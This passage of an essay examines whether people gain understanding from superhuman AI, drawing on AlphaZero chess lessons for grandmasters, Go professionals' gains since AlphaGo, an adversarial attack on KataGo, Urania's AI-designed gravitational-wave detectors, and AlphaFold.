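"New" has a weak sense here, because people may already know an idea that rarely appears in their games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that one of their best examples builds on a familiar trick.

### Teaching grandmasters with puzzles

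The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but without explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
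|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The preprint gives only percentages, but we can calculate the counts from the number of puzzles in each test. Together, the four players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, chance alone would seldom produce such a gain, but nobody knows whether they were. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle.

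The preprint describes no control group of players. The researchers compared the student networks with networks that had studied random positions, and the same comparison would have been useful for people. If grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions had improved just as much, they would have learned how AlphaZero generally plays rather than any particular concept. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and small, and present it as a proof of concept.

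The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a black pawn into advancing, and then brought it back. The extra move matters in one important line, where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's position, and without that advance White is lost. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained in their own words why the advanced pawn spoils one of Black's plans and gives White a target. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

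So this player gained an explanation of one position, and perhaps a habit that carries over to other positions. Neither the players nor the researchers managed to state the concept as a rule. Schut and colleagues write that labels tend to oversimplify these concepts, and they describe one only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board.

Another lesson, on giving up material to gain space, failed. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in the first test missed it in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples.

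Their preprint concludes that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this for some of the concepts that passed the filters, but it provides much less evidence about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge. The discarded 97.6 per cent of candidates were not all unteachable, since many were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position. But the filter favoured ideas that a network could learn from a few examples, so it could also have removed ideas that take long study. The method also cannot find a concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction. Finally, some of AlphaZero's strength comes from calculating further than people can, which may not involve any concept that could be taught.

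The student in the first filter was also a version of AlphaZero, and the concepts it learns easily may differ from those people learn easily. A concept that human minds cannot grasp could therefore pass both filters, and an attempt to teach it to people would look much like the failed lesson about space.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from machines for much longer. Professionals have studied with strong Go programs since 2017, when the programs became widely available, about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game.

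The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge each move. If KataGo's preferred move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 per cent, the decision scored 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. Average decision quality had changed little in 66 years, but it rose clearly after 2016. The increase was about 0.60 points for all but one move in each game. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if she improved this much and her opponent did not, her chance of winning would rise by roughly 18 percentage points, by KataGo's estimate.

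The exception was the first novel move in each game, meaning the first to depart from every earlier game in the database. These moves improved by a further 0.52 points. Before AlphaGo, they were 0.61 points worse than other moves, other things being equal, and afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse. Players also began leaving known sequences earlier in the game.

Players seem to have learned something from the programs that they could apply to unfamiliar positions. To test whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody had played before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. Memorising sequences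 doesn't explain these results well.

Comparing dates cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement, but an earlier study by Shin and others gives better evidence. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Korean players who lost access to the programs during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The article also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

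Other evidence suggests that copying played some part. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human and machine moves have become much more alike since 2017, and hypothesizes that people copy the machines' solutions and pass them on. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI changed opening moves only modestly and briefly. He looked at just the first two moves, where centuries of play had left little to discover, so his result is compatible with a larger change later in the game.

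The professionals, then, gained better judgement. Game records contain moves but not the reasons for them, so they cannot show whether a player could explain why a new move is good or only had a feel for it.

### A strategy that beats superhuman programs

Using KataGo as a judge assumes that its judgement is sound. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a serious exception. The researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it found what they call the cyclic attack.

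A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a smaller group, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, although a competent human player would easily see the danger. The attack succeeded even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions for each move.

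One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and, without a computer's help, used it to win convincingly against several superhuman programs. A machine discovered this strategy, and a person understood it well enough to use it against programs other than its original target. This is a clearer success than the chess lessons, although the idea was much easier. It also fits Burke's remark that a critic can be useful without understanding as much as the author.

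KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then adapted their attacker, which won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added more positions, another attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. The original attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the training made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it. These results do not show how well later versions resist such attacks.

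The weakness probably has little effect on Shin's measurements, since professionals seldom build such rings in the opening. It matters more to anyone who studies a machine's moves hoping to find a deep reason for them. A strange move may reflect an idea people have missed, as AlphaGo's 37th move did, or it may be a mistake that any club player could refute. Students can tell which it is only by testing the move.

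### Detectors that nobody had imagined

In physics, a search program has produced designs that people could later analyse. The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. Each observatory sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other, and the returning light reveals the difference.

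In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors for detecting gravitational waves. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, physicists have tried about ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years, while Urania explored thousands in a few weeks. It started from a grid of cells, each containing a device that splits light and four mirrors around it. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so one grid can represent many different detectors. Urania could then move from one layout to another by gradually changing numbers such as a mirror's transparency. It ran a thousand such searches in parallel, concentrated on the more promising designs, and removed parts that made no difference. The search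 took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

The researchers compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. They first had a computer adjust more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal, so that a new design could outperform Voyager only by having a better layout.

| Signals the detector should find | Better designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds, over a broad range | 7 | 4.2 times |
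| Distant mergers of early black holes | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 3 | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 39 | 5.3 times |

These add up to 59 designs, although the researchers elsewhere give the total as 50. The largest gains apply only at the best frequencies. Averaged over the whole range, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the adjusted Voyager, and the best neutron star design is 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that can detect events 4.1 times as far away covers about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many events.

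All these figures come from simulations. Early in the work, when the researchers tested designs at fewer than a hundred frequencies, Urania found detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and useless between them. Testing more frequencies solved that problem, but the main comparison still left out thermal noise, the small random motion of the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in the ones with very short cavities, so they had to adjust those designs again. One design still needs better coatings to deliver its full advantage. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few designs could be used to upgrade existing observatories if tests succeed.

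Krenn, Drori and Adhikari explain three of the designs in detail. They removed parts by hand, identified what each remaining part did, and related it to known physics. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors that weigh only ten grams, and the mirrors' movement changes the light, so that the two behave like a spring. This makes the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. To check this account, the researchers simulated mirrors of infinite mass, which light cannot move, and the amplification disappeared. They could therefore say why the design works and what would stop it working, as an explanation requires.

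Many of the designs also share an unusual layout, in which two lasers feed the arms from their far ends instead of one laser feeding both from the corner. This layout gives the same response as LIGO's, but with weaker lasers and one less thing to control. An engineer could use it in other detectors without running Urania again.

To make the neutron-star design simple enough to explain, the researchers accepted a version with half the sensitivity of the original. People therefore have an explanation of the simpler detector and a somewhat less complete explanation of the more sensitive one. For most designs in the collection, they have a better result but no explanation. Hanks, a journalist at The Debrief, wrote in 2025 that many of the tricks were still baffling, and quoted Krenn as saying that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done". That task seems feasible here,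 because every design consists of parts whose physics people already know.

### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a harder case because it predicts a protein's folded shape and estimates how reliable the prediction is, but does not explain why the protein folds that way. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from their sequence, relying heavily on related proteins from other species. If two places in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

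Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, called AlphaFold an oracle that gives no new understanding directly, but allowed that people might later extract some from it. The same year, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tried to find out what AlphaFold had learned by giving it candidate shapes for a protein and withholding the evolutionary data. Its estimates of reliability still distinguished good candidates from bad ones. They concluded that AlphaFold had learned an approximation of the energy of a folded chain and used the evolutionary data mainly to find roughly the right shape to start from.

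This explains how AlphaFold works more than how proteins fold. Biologists already knew that proteins tend to settle into shapes with low energy, and Roney and Ovchinnikov did not obtain an energy formula that a person could use without the network.

A later test gives some reason to doubt how much physics such models learn. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs also predict where a small molecule attaches to a protein. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered the amino acids there so that the molecule should no longer bind, but the programs often put it in the same place anyway. They seem to have relied on patterns in known structures rather than on physics. The test concerned newer models and a different task, so it does not refute Roney and Ovchinnikov's conclusion about folding.

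Biologists have still gained a great deal from AlphaFold's predictions. A predicted shape can help them see why a mutation disables a protein or where a drug might attach. AlphaFold supplies the shape but no explanation, so biologists work that out themselves.

### Microscope, muse or agent

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a computer can contribute to scientific understanding. They take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Someone who understands the seasons, for example, can tell at once that they would almost vanish if the Earth's axis were not tilted.

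A computer can act as a *microscope* by providing information that experiments cannot yet supply. For instance, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein uncovered new functions of the sugar chains attached to it. AlphaFold is mostly used this way. A computer can also be a *muse*, a source of surprising ideas that people then explain. When chemists calculated how ammonia behaves under high pressure, they expected tightly packed NH₃ molecules but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from the chemistry of acids, and could then apply the idea to other materials without a new simulation. Urania's detectors and AlphaZero's puzzles are also examples of this role.

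In the first two roles people do the understanding, but in the third, the *agent of understanding*, the machine does it itself. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues knew of no such system in 2022. They proposed that a machine would qualify if it could either recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or transfer its understanding to a human expert. They also proposed a test in which a machine or a person teaches a theory to a student, and a referee questions teacher and student separately. The teacher passes if the referee cannot tell teacher from student by the quality of their explanations.

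Some of the mathematical systems of 2026 have a good claim to meet the first condition. OpenAI's model applied towers of number fields, which mathematicians had used to pack spheres, to points in a plane. There is also some evidence for the second condition, since Kerr learns new ideas from models' explanations of AI-written papers. This resembles the teaching half of the proposed test, but no referee questions him and the model afterwards. The evidence from natural science is weaker. Google's AI co-scientist explained how genetic parasites spread among bacteria, but Penadés's group had already found the same explanation.

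The second condition is also too easy to meet unless the machine itself has to explain its discoveries. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's lines and physicists from Urania's designs, but in both cases people worked out the reasons. A book can give people scientific understanding without having any, and *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) says it is unclear whether an AI needs such understanding to do the same.

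Krenn, Pollice and colleagues go further and suggest that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it to someone else, even if the idea is far beyond what experts now know. If this were part of the definition, a machine that failed to explain something would not count as understanding it, so no machine could understand something that people cannot. Their first condition does not have this consequence, because a machine could meet it without teaching anyone.
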